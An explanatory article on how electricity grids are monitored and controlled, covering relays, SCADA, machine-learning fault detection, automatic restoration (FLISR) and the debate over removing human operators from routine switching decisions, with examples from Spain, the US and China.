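# Central AI Controllers in Power Systems and the Oversight of Automation Without Operators

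## How power grids are monitored and controlled today

In an electricity grid, a central controller is one computer system that receives measurements from a whole network or region and sends commands to its equipment. Grids have had such systems for decades. Trained operators, called dispatchers in some countries, use them in control rooms to watch the grid and order switching, changes in generation or disconnections. Some engineers and grid companies now propose that an artificial intelligence (AI) system take over this work, at least for recurring decisions. Others want AI only to advise operators, or want to spread the automation over many small controllers close to the equipment. Knowing how much of a grid already runs without human approval, and how operators handle the rest, helps in judging these proposals.

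### The network and its faults

Transmission lines carry bulk power over long distances at high voltage, and distribution lines carry it at lower voltage to homes and businesses. According to FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), an introduction by staff of the US federal energy regulator, generators produce electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts, and transformers raise it to between 100,000 and 765,000 volts for transmission. Distribution lines generally run below 100,000 volts, and most American homes receive 120 and 240 volts. High voltage reduces the power lost as heat. A line with resistance R loses power equal to R times the square of the current. Delivering power P at voltage V takes a current of roughly P/V, so the loss is roughly R(P/V)², and doubling the voltage cuts it to a quarter.

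Transmission and distribution networks also differ in shape. Transmission is a mesh in which several paths link any two points. Electricity flows along all of them at once, and nobody can steer it the way a valve steers water in a pipe. If one line goes out of service, its flow moves to the others almost immediately, and customers usually notice nothing unless those lines overload and go out of service too. Distribution lines have traditionally been radial, with a single path from the substation to each customer. A break cuts off everyone beyond it until a crew repairs the damage or someone closes a switch to a neighbouring line. Ordinary household power cuts usually start on a distribution line, while blackouts that cover whole countries happen on the transmission grid.

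Frequency and voltage have to stay within limits everywhere on the grid. Frequency (60 cycles a second in North America, 50 in Europe) rises when generators produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. Voltage is more local and depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no useful work but sustains the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines. Voltage falls when there is too little reactive power and rises when there is too much. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so grid companies have to supply or absorb it near where the voltage needs correcting.

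A fault is an abnormal electrical connection or break, such as a short circuit after lightning strikes a line or a tree falls on it. Protective relays respond first. These local devices measure current and voltage and, when either moves outside set limits, open a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. Many faults are temporary, such as when a branch brushes the wire and falls away, so the relay often closes the breaker again after a preset delay. If the fault is still there, the breaker reopens and stays open until a crew repairs the line. If the main relay fails, backup relays with longer delays disconnect a larger area.

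### What reaches the control room

A system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) carries measurements to the control room and commands back to the equipment. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Department of Energy, describes it as the primary tool for observing and controlling equipment remotely. The energy management system (EMS) is software that runs on top of SCADA and uses its readings to assess whether the transmission grid is secure. According to the engineering magazine *Potentials* (2017), the EMS calculates power flows from the sensor data, then works out what would happen if something failed.

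Between the readings and that judgement comes state estimation. A large grid delivers thousands of measurements, and they never quite agree: meters drift, some stop working, and readings arrive at slightly different moments. State estimation calculates the set of voltages across the grid that best fits all of the readings together, with the more accurate meters counting for more. Once the voltages are known, so is the flow on every line, including lines whose meters have failed. (A statistical test on the leftover disagreement helps to single out bad readings.)

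Contingency analysis starts from this estimate. The software removes one line or generator from the model, calculates the new flows, puts the component back, and repeats the process with the next one. Operators use this to check the N-1 criterion, the rule that the grid must stay within its emergency limits after the sudden loss of its single most important component.

The picture on an operator's screen is partly calculated, and it depends on the model used. Cassiadoro and colleagues give an example from Europe, where a coupler, the breaker that joins two halves of a substation, opened. Power flows shifted, several lines overloaded, and within 20 seconds the grid had split into two islands. Engineers knew that the coupler could open, but their studies left out the case because the models they used didn't represent individual breakers.

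### Who acts, and how fast

Deadlines in grid control range from thousandths of a second to months. According to the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), a disturbance can grow into instability within seconds or tens of seconds, too fast for anyone in a control room to respond. Most of the figures below come from that report, FERC, and Cassiadoro and colleagues. The 30-second figure for generators comes from EEPower's *Frequency Control in a Power System*.

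| Time available | What or who acts | Typical figures |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protective relays and circuit breakers | A few cycles of the current, usually under a tenth of a second |
| Under a second | Special protection schemes, which trip generators or disconnect customers after particular outages | Whole action complete in less than one second |
| Seconds | Governors on each generator, then automatic generation control from the control centre | Governors start in a fraction of a second, reach full response in about 30 seconds and hold it for at least 15 minutes |
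| Minutes | Operators | A few minutes for a familiar event, 15 to 30 for a new one; at most 30 to make the grid N-1 secure again |
| Hours and longer | Planning engineers | Studies 4 to 24 hours ahead, then a week, 45 days and up to 12 months |

Automatic generation control is already a central controller that adjusts generators without a person approving each change. Every few seconds, a computer at the control centre compares the grid's frequency and its power exchanges with neighbouring grids against their scheduled values, then sends generators new output levels. Cassiadoro and colleagues report that the program commonly suspends itself when a data point fails or goes bad, and the operator then has to dispatch generators by hand until someone fixes the problem.

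The National Research Council describes a more drastic example at the Bonneville Power Administration, a US federal agency that runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest. The agency has a scheme to protect a 4,800-megawatt link to California. Detectors at both ends of about fifty high-voltage lines report any outage to two control centres. Computers there, installed in triplicate so that one can fail, run the signals through the equivalent of about 1,000 logic gates to identify which combination of lines is out. They then send commands to power stations to disconnect hydroelectric generators, all before an operator could read the first alarm. Across the agency's links to California, schemes of this sort can disconnect up to 2,700 megawatts of generation, about the output of two or three large nuclear reactors.

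Engineers presumably accept this automation because they listed the dangerous outages beforehand and fixed the response to each. The grid already acts without operators on timescales shorter than about a minute, and nobody in the debate proposes to put people back in control there. Planning engineers, who work hours or days ahead, have time to study and argue. The dispute is about the minutes in between, when people still work out what has happened and decide what to switch.

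People still hold that layer for practical reasons. Cassiadoro and colleagues found in 2021 that very little of the research on AI for power grids had reached a live grid. Choi (2026) listed obstacles that remained in *Control Room of the Future*, a talk from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. Confidentiality agreements keep developers from getting the data they would need for training. Security rules keep cloud computing out of the control room. Extreme events may not resemble anything in a model's training data, and it is unclear how the certification that operators must hold would apply to a machine.

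### An operator's hour

During normal operation, an operator watches generation, demand, voltage and frequency, and keeps enough generating capacity in reserve to cover a sudden loss. Much of the work is switching for maintenance. When a crew needs a line dead, the operator follows a switching programme, an ordered list of steps for taking the line out of service and later bringing it back, and telephones neighbouring control rooms to keep them informed. North American reliability standards require someone to assess, at least every 30 minutes, whether the grid would survive the next failure.

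Some of this work is dull, which Cassiadoro and colleagues consider a hazard because people make more mistakes in repetitive work that doesn't occupy them. Other tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them, but must still stay competent at them.

During a disturbance, the loss of one large power station or line can set off hundreds of alarms, and a major event can set off thousands. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, from the same laboratory as Choi, uses a figure of 1,000 alarms an hour. Several limits may be breached at once, each with its own deadline. The most serious breaches require immediate action, a severe frequency deviation requires action within five minutes, and some voltage problems require it within thirty. The operator has to work out which alarms are causes and which are consequences, then decide what to deal with first.

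Kroposki draws on the psychologist Gary Klein to describe how operators decide what to do. Experienced operators usually recognise the situation as similar to one they have met before and recall what worked, rather than comparing a list of options. They check that response with a quick study or simulation if there's time, then give the instruction. They can change what generators produce, reconfigure the network by opening and closing switches, or adjust demand, which in the worst case means cutting customers off. Cassiadoro and colleagues think operators underuse reconfiguration because the usual control-room software doesn't analyse which switching would help.

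The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 shows both what operators can do within minutes and when events move too fast for them. Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33. In the preceding half hour, power had twice begun to swing back and forth between distant parts of the European grid, first at 12:03 and then at 12:19. Operators in Spain had a procedure for this, which Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission company, describes as a continually updated agreement with its French counterpart. One of the procedure's main measures is to fix the flow on a direct-current link between the two countries. The operators also switched 11 transmission lines, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), and *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) adds that they cut exchanges with neighbouring grids.

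These measures damped the swings, but they also left the transmission lines more lightly loaded, which pushes voltage up. Spain's main defence against high voltage was its shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which operators connected and disconnected by hand. Minutes earlier, they had disconnected some of them when the swings pulled the voltage down. About 58% of the reactor capacity was in service at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official inquiry by European grid companies and regulators. The operators had no time to connect the rest. As Power Magazine explains, each reconnection needed a decision and then processing time.

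Generators started to disconnect at 12:32:57, and by 12:33:19, 22 seconds later, the peninsula had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) gives about 78 seconds because it counts from the last moment the grid was still secure.

People were too slow to respond, at least in the last minute, but this doesn't prove that a machine should have the job, because automatic devices did much of the damage in that minute. Protection equipment disconnected the generators, in many cases on settings that ENTSO-E's panel found did not match the requirements or what the grid needed. Automatic load shedding then ran as designed but could not stop the collapse, because the problem was excess voltage. Connecting a reactor also doesn't require AI, and the National Research Council lists local voltage relays among the ordinary ways to do it. According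 to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the panel wants a detailed analysis of automatic activation and, where appropriate, a common European approach. This supports more automation in the minutes layer, but it does not settle whether that automation should be central or local, or whether it needs to learn.

### Routine decisions and the human part in them

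Proposals to remove operators usually concern routine decisions, which are recurring operating choices with a known set of responses. For example, when a tree falls on a distribution line, the operator isolates the damaged section and restores supply to the neighbouring ones. Some companies already leave this job to software known as FLISR (fault location, isolation and service restoration). Another example is the Spanish reactor, a coil that someone connects when the voltage passes a set value.

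The response to the Spanish oscillations is a borderline case of routine work. Operators followed a written procedure with familiar steps, and went through it twice in half an hour. But each step used up some of the margin against high voltage, and whether another was still wise depended on the condition of the whole grid at that moment. A company that counts such a case as routine would hand over much more to automation than one that doesn't, so a proposal to automate routine work is ambiguous unless it defines the term.

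*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper from the Arctic University of Norway on AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes four arrangements that differ in how far people take part. Opening a switch to isolate a damaged stretch of line can illustrate all four.

With a human in the loop, the system proposes opening a switch and waits for the operator's approval. With a human on the loop, the system opens the switch itself while the operator watches and can interrupt or take over. Sharma and Pursiainen consider this the crucial difference, since only the first arrangement makes approval part of the decision. The difference is larger in practice because a switch opens in about a second, so an operator who disagrees will usually have to close it again rather than stop it from opening.

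With the human out of the loop, the system opens the switch without an operator, within limits that someone set in advance. At most, somebody reads the log afterwards. A human in command decides beforehand which switches the system may open, under what conditions, and when it must stop and hand over control. This role can be combined with any of the other arrangements. For example, the engineer who chooses a relay's settings is in command of it in this sense, even though nobody is in the loop when it trips.

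Given proper safeguards, Sharma and Pursiainen would leave people out of the loop for millisecond balancing and the prevention of cascading failures. They would keep people on the loop for steady running and put a human in command during large crises. For restoring supply and reconfiguring the network, they want people in the loop, approving every action, because errors there can do major harm. They argue for these assignments but don't test them, and many advocates of automation reject that last requirement. The advocates would answer that restoring supply to a street after a tree falls is among the least consequential kinds of grid switching. Both sides could be right if Sharma and Pursiainen have a regional transmission grid in mind and the advocates a single distribution line.

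Advocates of a central AI controller want one system to diagnose faults and do the switching for a whole network, without involving operators in routine decisions. In the advisory approach, AI sorts the alarms, runs simulations and recommends an action, but the operator still gives the order. Choi and Kroposki's laboratory is pursuing this approach with an assistant called eGridGPT. Others prefer many local controllers, each managing its own part of the grid, although Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, warn that a mistake in a decentralised AI-driven grid could also cause a widespread blackout.

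## How a central AI controller finds a fault and restores supply

When a tree falls on a distribution line, a protective relay usually disconnects the line before any central computer receives a report of the fault. The central controller then collects measurements, confirms the fault, identifies its type, finds the damaged section, disconnects it and restores supply to everyone else. Engineers had rules and formulas for these steps long before machine learning, and fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) software can run on them alone. A trained model may take over one or more of these steps, so the label "AI controller" covers everything from conventional switching software with a single learned component to systems that have learned to choose which switches to operate.

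### Collecting the data

SCADA delivers switch positions, currents and voltages, typically every few seconds. These readings show that a breaker has opened, but they often miss the short circuit itself because a relay clears it between two readings. Relays and digital fault recorders capture the fault by storing thousands of voltage and current samples a second.

Phasor measurement units (PMUs) measure the size of the alternating-current wave and its phase angle (how far through its cycle the wave is), and stamp each reading with satellite time. The controller can then compare voltages many miles apart at the same instant. Distribution networks need a more accurate version, the micro-PMU, because angles differ much less over short lines. Micro-PMUs are expensive, so companies install them at only a few points.

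The trade magazine T&D World describes two further sources of information. Communicating fault indicators on the line detect a surge of fault current passing them and report it to the control room. Customers' smart meters can signal when power fails and when it returns, though this helps only if the signals arrive in time.

### Detecting and classifying the fault

Relays ordinarily detect faults by checking measurements against set limits. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by a committee of protection engineers, points out that a relay is already a classifier in the machine-learning sense. It turns measurements into a few features, such as current or impedance, and compares them with thresholds that separate "fault" from "no fault". Engineers choose these thresholds from physics and experience, whereas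 a trained model learns its dividing line from labelled examples and can combine hundreds of features.

This could help most with high-impedance faults, in which a live wire touches something that conducts poorly, such as sand, asphalt or a branch. The resulting current is often too small to trip a fuse or relay (Martinez-Velasco, Serrano-Fontova et al., 2025, *Survey on Methods for Detection, Classification and Location of Faults*).

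A fault detector's overall score is a poor guide to whether it is good enough to use. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, tested three trained detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt double line. All three scored above 0.999 on AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates two classes, here fault and no fault, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then set each detector to give a false alarm in roughly one of every 1,000 fault-free time windows, and measured the share of windows with a fully developed fault that it missed. The best model, built from decision trees, missed 0.007%. The simplest, a logistic regression, missed 1.99%, about 280 times as many.

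The next step after a fault occurs is to find its type. A short circuit can involve one, two or all three of a line's phase wires, with or without the ground, which gives 11 types. The older rule compares the phases to find those whose voltage has dropped and whose current has risen. The type matters because the formula for the distance to the fault uses different voltages and currents for each type. *Impedance-Based Fault Location Experience* (Zimmerman and Costello, 2010) describes a relay on a 48-mile line that mistook a fault on one phase for a fault on the other two and reported a distance of −143 miles. With the right type, the same measurements gave 6.8 miles, which field reports later confirmed.

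Trained models can classify faults from very few sensors. In *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks*, Phung, Le and Nguyen (2026) simulated about 9,000 faults on each of three IEEE test feeders, which are standard model networks with 13, 34 and 123 nodes. The models received voltages from three points, just before and during the fault, and classified each fault as one of three types. They were right in 90 to 96% of cases when the sensors were accurate to about 1%, and in 96 to 99% of cases with micro-PMUs.

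The remaining errors came mainly from the sensors. On the smallest feeder, without measurement error, the models classified almost every fault correctly, so a better algorithm would have added little. With the 1% sensors, accuracy there fell to 66% for faults with a resistance of 32 to 100 ohms, because the voltage dip was about as small as the sensor error. Relays are least reliable on these faults, and the trained models were also less accurate on them, at least when given only a snapshot of the voltage and no waveform.

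Phung and colleagues also let the model withhold uncertain answers. When it withheld the least certain 4 to 16%, accuracy on the rest rose to 99%. A central controller could likewise switch automatically after clear faults and pass doubtful ones to an operator.

### Locating the fault

During a short circuit, current flows from the substation along the line to the fault. Dividing the voltage at the substation by this current gives the impedance of that stretch of line. Impedance has two parts: resistance, which turns power into heat, and reactance, which comes mostly from the magnetic field around the wires. The fault itself, perhaps an arc or a branch, adds an unknown resistance. Locators therefore use only the reactance, as ABB's *Impedance Based Fault Location* explains. Reactance grows in proportion to length, so:

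distance to fault = measured reactance ÷ reactance per mile

If the measured reactance is 2.4 ohms and the line has 0.8 ohms per mile, the fault is 3 miles away.

The full equation shows when this goes wrong. Let V and I be the voltage and current at the substation, Z the impedance of the whole line, and m the fraction of the line between the substation and the fault. Let R be the resistance of the fault and F the current through it. Then:

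V = mZI + RF

Dividing by I leaves mZ plus an error term, RF/I. If F and I rise and fall in step, the error term is purely resistive and does not affect the reactance. If other sources also feed the fault, or customers are drawing a heavy load, F and I are usually out of step and the estimate shifts.

Measurements from both ends of the line remove most of this problem. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, describes the method. The voltage at the fault must come out the same whichever end the calculation starts from. If S and T mark the two ends and both currents flow into the line, this gives:

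V(S) − mZI(S) = V(T) − (1 − m)ZI(T)

The fault resistance no longer appears, leaving m as the only unknown. The readings must be taken at the same instant, so synchronised PMUs are useful.

Even the one-ended formula can work well on a transmission line. Zimmerman and Costello report repeated faults on a 345-kilovolt line 28.16 miles long. The relay at one end estimated a distance to the fault of 17.28 miles, and the relay at the other end estimated 10.00 miles. A lineman found a broken farm sprinkler spraying liquid manure close to the wires, 17.8 miles from the first end.

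Faults are harder to locate on distribution feeders because the feeders branch. On one 5.47-mile feeder, a relay estimated that the fault was 3.02 miles from the substation, which matched two places on different branches. A crew found a tree against the main line at one of them. Fault indicators can show which location is correct, because only those between the substation and the fault register the fault current.

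A trained model can instead learn how a fault at each place changes the voltages across the feeder. In *Robustness of Spatio-temporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Location*, Karabulut, Manna and Develder (2026) trained models to choose among 25 fault positions on the 123-node feeder, using voltage sensors at 25 points. They simulated all 11 fault types under varying loads and cut the results into 2.5 million overlapping windows of 20 milliseconds, half of them without a fault. A model that processed each sensor separately scored about 86 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly chosen positions. Graph neural networks, which also use a map of how the sensors connect, scored about 95.

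The researchers then changed the feeder's switch settings so that faults caused smaller voltage changes, and trained new models for that layout. The graph networks' scores fell to between 86 and 88. Even the earlier score of 95 may be too high, because the researchers assigned windows to the training and test sets at random, and overlapping windows from one simulated fault could have landed in both.

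### Training on simulated faults

Nearly all of these models learn from simulations. A program calculates the voltages and currents that would follow a fault of known type, location and resistance, and stores them with those facts as labels. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error in its predictions of the labels. The developers then test the model on examples they kept out of training. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025) describes a typical way to add variety, which is to change the line lengths, loads, fault positions and properties of the surrounding grid from one simulated case to the next.

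Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection*, examined 119 studies and found that only 16% used real-world data. One reason they give is confidentiality agreements. Laws on critical infrastructure also often stop companies from sharing recordings, and many companies have no system for archiving them. Faults are rare at any one place, and a fault may interrupt the communications that carry the data. An expert may also have to combine several sources to label a single recording. The shortage led to *PROTECT-90* (2026), an open collection of simulated high-voltage faults that Oelhaf and colleagues used for their detector test.

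High scores are easy to get in simulation. All six models in *Robust Fault Detection and Classification in Power Systems* (2026) scored above 99% on clean test data. Phung and colleagues recreated the conditions of an earlier study, with no measurement error and no fault above 10 ohms. Every set of sensors they tried, including sets placed at random, classified at least 99.9% of faults correctly, so the test was too easy to distinguish good designs from bad ones.

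*Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,053 real recordings from the French transmission grid, with no labels to show which ones contained faults. Many seemed to show ordinary switching. The researchers wrote a detector with fixed rules, which needs no training data, and checked its results by hand on 300 recordings. It caught 96.6% of the faults, but only 79.2% of its detections were correct. They chose many of the 300 to cover each part of the detector, so the rates for the whole archive may differ. Such a detector could label recordings for training a model, but the model would then learn some of the detector's mistakes.

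### Isolating the fault and restoring supply

For example, a feeder might have four sections in a row, each with 1,000 customers. Switch A separates sections one and two, switch B separates two and three, and switch C separates three and four. All three are normally closed, so power flows from the substation through every section. At the far end, a normally open switch, D, leads to a neighbouring line. The substation and switches A, B and C each have a fault indicator.

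A tree falls on section two:

1. The breaker at the substation trips, recloses onto the fault, trips again and locks open. All 4,000 customers are without power.
2. The indicators at the substation and at A have registered fault current, and those at B and C have not. The fault is therefore between A and B.
3. The controller opens A and B, which cuts section two off on both sides.
4. It closes the substation breaker, and the 1,000 customers in section one get power back through the feeder head.
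5. It closes D, and the 2,000 customers in sections three and four get power from the neighbouring line.

The 1,000 customers in section two wait for the repair crew. The controller must open A and B before it closes the breaker or D, because closing either one first would feed the fault again.

Where the switches have fault indicators, the controller does not need a trained model to locate the fault, and a trained model might be less accurate. When Phung and colleagues divided their feeders into four zones, models using three ordinary voltage sensors identified the correct zone in 78 to 81% of cases, and models using micro-PMUs did so in 83 to 94%. If the model picks the wrong zone, the controller could connect the neighbouring line to the fault. A trained model is more useful where a company has a few voltage sensors but no indicators at the switches.

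Before step 5, the controller has to check that the neighbouring line has enough spare capacity. Suppose the line can carry 10 megawatts and sections three and four need 2 megawatts each. If it already carries 5 megawatts, the total is 9 and the plan works. If it carries 7, the total is 11 and the line overloads. Its own relay may then disconnect it, leaving everyone on that line without power as well as the 2,000 customers the plan was meant to help. The controller could instead open C first and restore only section four, for a total of 9 megawatts.

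The controller also needs to account for changes in load during the repair, which can take hours. T&D World recommends simulating the forecast load and local generation for the whole period, including every intermediate switching step. A plan that works at two in the afternoon may overload the line at six, when people come home and rooftop solar output falls.

If operator approval adds four minutes, 3,000 customers wait four minutes longer for power, or 12,000 customer-minutes in total. The 1,000 customers in section two are unaffected because they are waiting for the crew anyway.

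The delay from waiting for approval can be small compared with the time automation saves. Suppose automatic switching takes one minute, while a crew that has to find the fault and work the switches by hand takes an hour. The 3,000 customers then lose 3,000 customer-minutes with automation and 180,000 without it, a saving of 177,000. Waiting for approval reduces that saving by about 7%. In this example, most of the benefit comes from remote switching and only a little from removing the operator. The share lost to waiting would grow in a storm, when many faults wait for the same operator.

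A short list of rules covers every case in a network with four sections, but a network with 40 switches has about a trillion combinations of open and closed positions. Conventional software searches them with optimisation methods and rejects any plan that breaks a limit. A trained model can propose a good plan almost at once, and the software can then check that one plan.

### Control learned by trial and error

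One way to train such a model is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and gradually comes to prefer actions that earn more. An early example for the power grid is Grid Mind, which Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed to keep voltages within limits rather than to clear faults. State Grid Corporation of China sponsored the work. (Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind assistant is a separate project.)

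The program receives information called the state, which consists of the power flows on lines and transformers and the voltage and phase angle at each node. An action sets the target voltage of each generator to one of five values between 95% and 105% of normal, so five generators allow up to 3,125 combinations. The reward is high if all voltages end up between 95% and 105% of normal, lower if some fall outside that range, and lowest if the calculation finds no workable operating point. The program averages the reward over the number of actions, so fixing the problem in one step scores better than fixing it in four.

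Grid Mind uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run value Q of taking action a in state s. After each attempt, training moves the estimate towards:

r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Once trained, the program picks the action with the highest Q.

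Every action first goes to a power-flow solver, which calculates the voltages that would result. If they are all within limits, the attempt ends. If not, the program tries another action from the new state, up to a maximum number of tries. In training, the solver replaces the grid, so a bad choice does no damage. In a control room, the same calculation could screen an action before it reaches any equipment. Although their paper's title includes the word "autonomous", Diao and colleagues also wanted human operators to verify each action first.

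The researchers tested Grid Mind on a model grid with 14 nodes, using 10,000 operating conditions in which loads varied by up to 20% and one of four lines might be out of service. After several hundred attempts, it solved most cases in fewer than two actions. In a final test on 10,000 new cases, the reward dropped suddenly at around case 4,100 because the program had taken a random action. Reinforcement learning needs such exploration in training, and the researchers had left the rate of random actions at one in 1,000. A company would have to turn off this exploration on a live grid.

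Later work applied the same approach to switching. The University at Buffalo's *AI could remediate future power outages, study finds* (2024) describes a model, developed with the University of Texas at Dallas, that combines reinforcement learning with a map of the network. In test networks, the model found alternative routes for electricity in microseconds, compared with minutes to hours for conventional methods. The university said using it on real grids would need further research. In a 2025 review, Oelhaf and colleagues still called reinforcement learning for grid protection exploratory.

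### The operator's approval as a setting

T&D World reports that some grid companies have fully automated FLISR, while others require an operator to review and approve the final switching. A single program can offer both options as settings.

G&W Electric's *A Matter of Scale* (2019), a supplier's account of its own product, describes an installation for a utility in Illinois. A central server receives SCADA data and sends commands to 69-kilovolt switches, at first 12 and later 44. The software can be set to off, to semi-automatic, in which it lists the switching steps for operators to carry out, or to on, in which it carries them out itself. G&W Electric says that automatic switching typically takes a few seconds, and switching that a person has validated takes five minutes or more.

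The utility ran the system in semi-automatic mode for six months. Three faults occurred in that time, and the switching steps the system proposed gave the utility enough confidence to change to automatic mode. This change took the operator out of the loop and required no new equipment or software.

Three cases are very little evidence. Even if the software had a 63% chance of failing each time, it would get three right in a row about one time in 20. The engineers had presumably tested it in other ways, and they could read its logic, which is harder with a trained model. In *SI-Assisted Fault Detection*, a technology profile updated in February 2026 ("SI" is its term for AI), Idaho National Laboratory expects AI fault detection to need significantly more testing and evidence if it trips lines or controls equipment by itself.

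### Why the relays stay

A central loop cannot replace protective relays, mainly because it is too slow. Primary protection usually clears a short circuit on a distribution line in 20 to 50 milliseconds, according to Karabulut and colleagues. A SCADA system that reads its sensors every few seconds would often first detect the fault after the breaker had opened. FLISR is designed for this delay and waits until the relay has finished reclosing and locked open. A relay also works when communications fail. If it had to wait for a central command, a broken link would leave the fault connected.

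Some trained models are fast enough. In Oelhaf and colleagues' test on the 90-kilovolt line, the three detectors typically responded within 1.3 to 1.8 milliseconds, not counting the time for signal filtering, communication, computing or opening the breaker. But they used measurements from eight places at once, which a central controller would first have to collect. A company could put a similar model in the substation and feed it local measurements, but that would be a relay with a learned threshold rather than a central controller.

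The PSRC engineers oppose replacing relay logic with AI without a clear reason, even where the existing method sometimes fails. They question why a model that uses the same features as the relay should separate faults any better, or why one that uses abstract features with no visible link to the physics should work where the physics-based method did not. Oelhaf and colleagues' trained detectors did far better than a simple rule based on unbalanced current, which missed 38% of fault windows. This doesn't resolve the engineers' objection, because the rule was only a reference and not a properly set relay.

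PSRC would rather add AI where physical models are weak. One product already uses a neural network this way on transmission lines. After a fault on one phase, the relay disconnects only that phase, but the two live wires beside it can keep an arc burning at the fault. If the relay reconnects the phase too early, the fault returns. The neural network detects when the arc has gone out.

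## The case for taking operators out of routine decisions

Advocates of removing operators from routine decisions are content to leave the first fraction of a second to protective relays. They want to change the minutes afterwards, when a person or a program has to decide which switches to open and close. Nobody sets out their whole case in one place. Engineers, laboratories and grid companies each defend parts of it, and the parts add up to an argument with five premises:

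1. Routine responses are repeatable, so engineers can fix them in advance.
2. Waiting for a person's approval makes outages longer.
3. The grid now produces more data and more decisions than a control room can keep up with.
4. A controller with measurements from the whole network finds better responses than a device that measures only its own part.
5. On these tasks the machine makes mistakes no more often than people do, and its mistakes do no more harm.

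If all five are true, an operator who has to approve each routine action adds delay and little else.

### Who holds each premise

Brian Deaver manages research on distribution networks at the non-profit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). In T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* (2026), he calls FLISR's automatic response to faults a high-value solution. Several large American companies have bought such systems. By March 2025, National Grid had about 152,000 of its New York customers, roughly 9%, on 350 FLISR schemes, and it wants to reach 60%.

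Deaver also explains that solar panels and batteries can make a response less repeatable. Early FLISR logic could assume that all the power on a feeder came from the substation, but these sources now feed in along the line, which complicates both isolating the fault and restoring supply. A fixed response works only while the network still matches the situations the engineers listed.

Even some people who expect operators to stay agree that human involvement causes delay. Idaho National Laboratory predicts that AI fault detectors will mostly be passive tools for their first few years, with no authority over equipment. It adds that human review limits the detectors' potential speed advantage.

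Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), engineers at universities in China and Denmark, base their case in *A-CPES* on dispatchers' workload, mainly in scheduling rather than in handling faults. Licensed dispatchers now decide which scheduling problem to solve, what to do when it has no solution, and in what order to carry out the switching. Wind and solar power force them to revise the schedule more often during the day, and the number of dispatchers cannot grow as fast. If a plan changes every fifteen minutes and a person must understand each version before it takes effect, that person becomes the bottleneck.

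Zhang and colleagues would still have a person check the AI system's work at fixed checkpoints when the schedule changes during the day. They would let the system handle voltage control and battery scheduling by itself within limits, and have it call someone when conditions moved outside them.

FLISR has developed towards a central view of the network. T&D World traces it from the 1990s, through schemes in which neighbouring devices communicate and central systems that follow rules, to the software that now manages a whole distribution network. Local readings at a switch don't show whether a neighbouring line has room for another 2,000 customers. Huang (2026) reports in China Energy News that China Southern Power Grid, a state company serving five southern provinces and regions, has a model that can simulate a year's 8,760 hourly operating conditions within an hour. The model gives a much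 wider view than any operator has, but that does not guarantee better switching decisions.

Companies that run FLISR in automatic mode act on the premise about mistakes. But the results quoted for them cover customer interruptions and outage minutes avoided, and don't include wrong actions.

### Automatic restoration in China

The best-known recent trial took place at a 110-kilovolt substation in Shenzhen. Xinhua reported the result on 3 March 2025 in *China's first AI-powered self-healing power grid system successfully tested*. The system detects a fault, generates a restoration plan and switches to a backup supply. China Daily, citing China Southern's Shenzhen bureau, reported that this took 17 seconds on a simulated fault. The bureau called the system autonomous and did not mention an operator approving the plan. Control was probably local, since the bureau installed the system at a single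 substation.

The bureau also called the result a 95% improvement on manual operation. If that refers to time, manual operation takes 17 ÷ 0.05 = 340 seconds, or a little under six minutes. Someone who restores supply that quickly is presumably switching from a control room, not driving to the site. So the Shenzhen figure, unlike most in this debate, seems to compare automatic switching with remote switching by a person. On this reading, automation saves about five and a half minutes, based on one staged fault.

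State Grid, the larger of the two state companies, reported a far bigger gain in 2022. It ran a system for a month at Qitailu, a residential community of just over 200 families in Urumqi. According to the state-owned Science and Technology Daily, whose account Chen repeats in *China's AI-driven power grid can recover from a blackout in 3 seconds*, an outage that usually took six to ten hours to fix took three seconds with the system. Small computers near the equipment located the fault, isolated it and rerouted the supply without human intervention, so this was local control on the low-voltage network.

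The six to ten hours include finding and repairing the damaged cable, whereas the three seconds cover only switching to another path, and somebody still has to repair the cable. A community of that size may also have very few faults in a month, and the account does not include the number.

Newer equipment from a State Grid research institute is faster still. It isolates a fault and restores supply within about a tenth of a second, according to The Star's *China sends 0.1-second blackout recovery technology to protect power grids* (January 2026), which again takes the figure from Science and Technology Daily. The companies involved have installed it across China and exported it to 12 countries. At this speed the equipment does the job of a protective relay, which has never waited for an operator, so its performance is not evidence of what happens when operators stop approving switching.

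China Southern has published figures for its whole network. Huang gives a "self-healing rate" of 97.7% for distribution, more than 60 percentage points higher than in 2020, but does not define the rate. It could be the share of lines with automatic switching or the share of faults that the software resolved by itself, which would be very different achievements. Huang also reports that 99.5% of substations have no staff on site, but operators can still run these substations from a control room, so the figure does not show whether people or software make the decisions.

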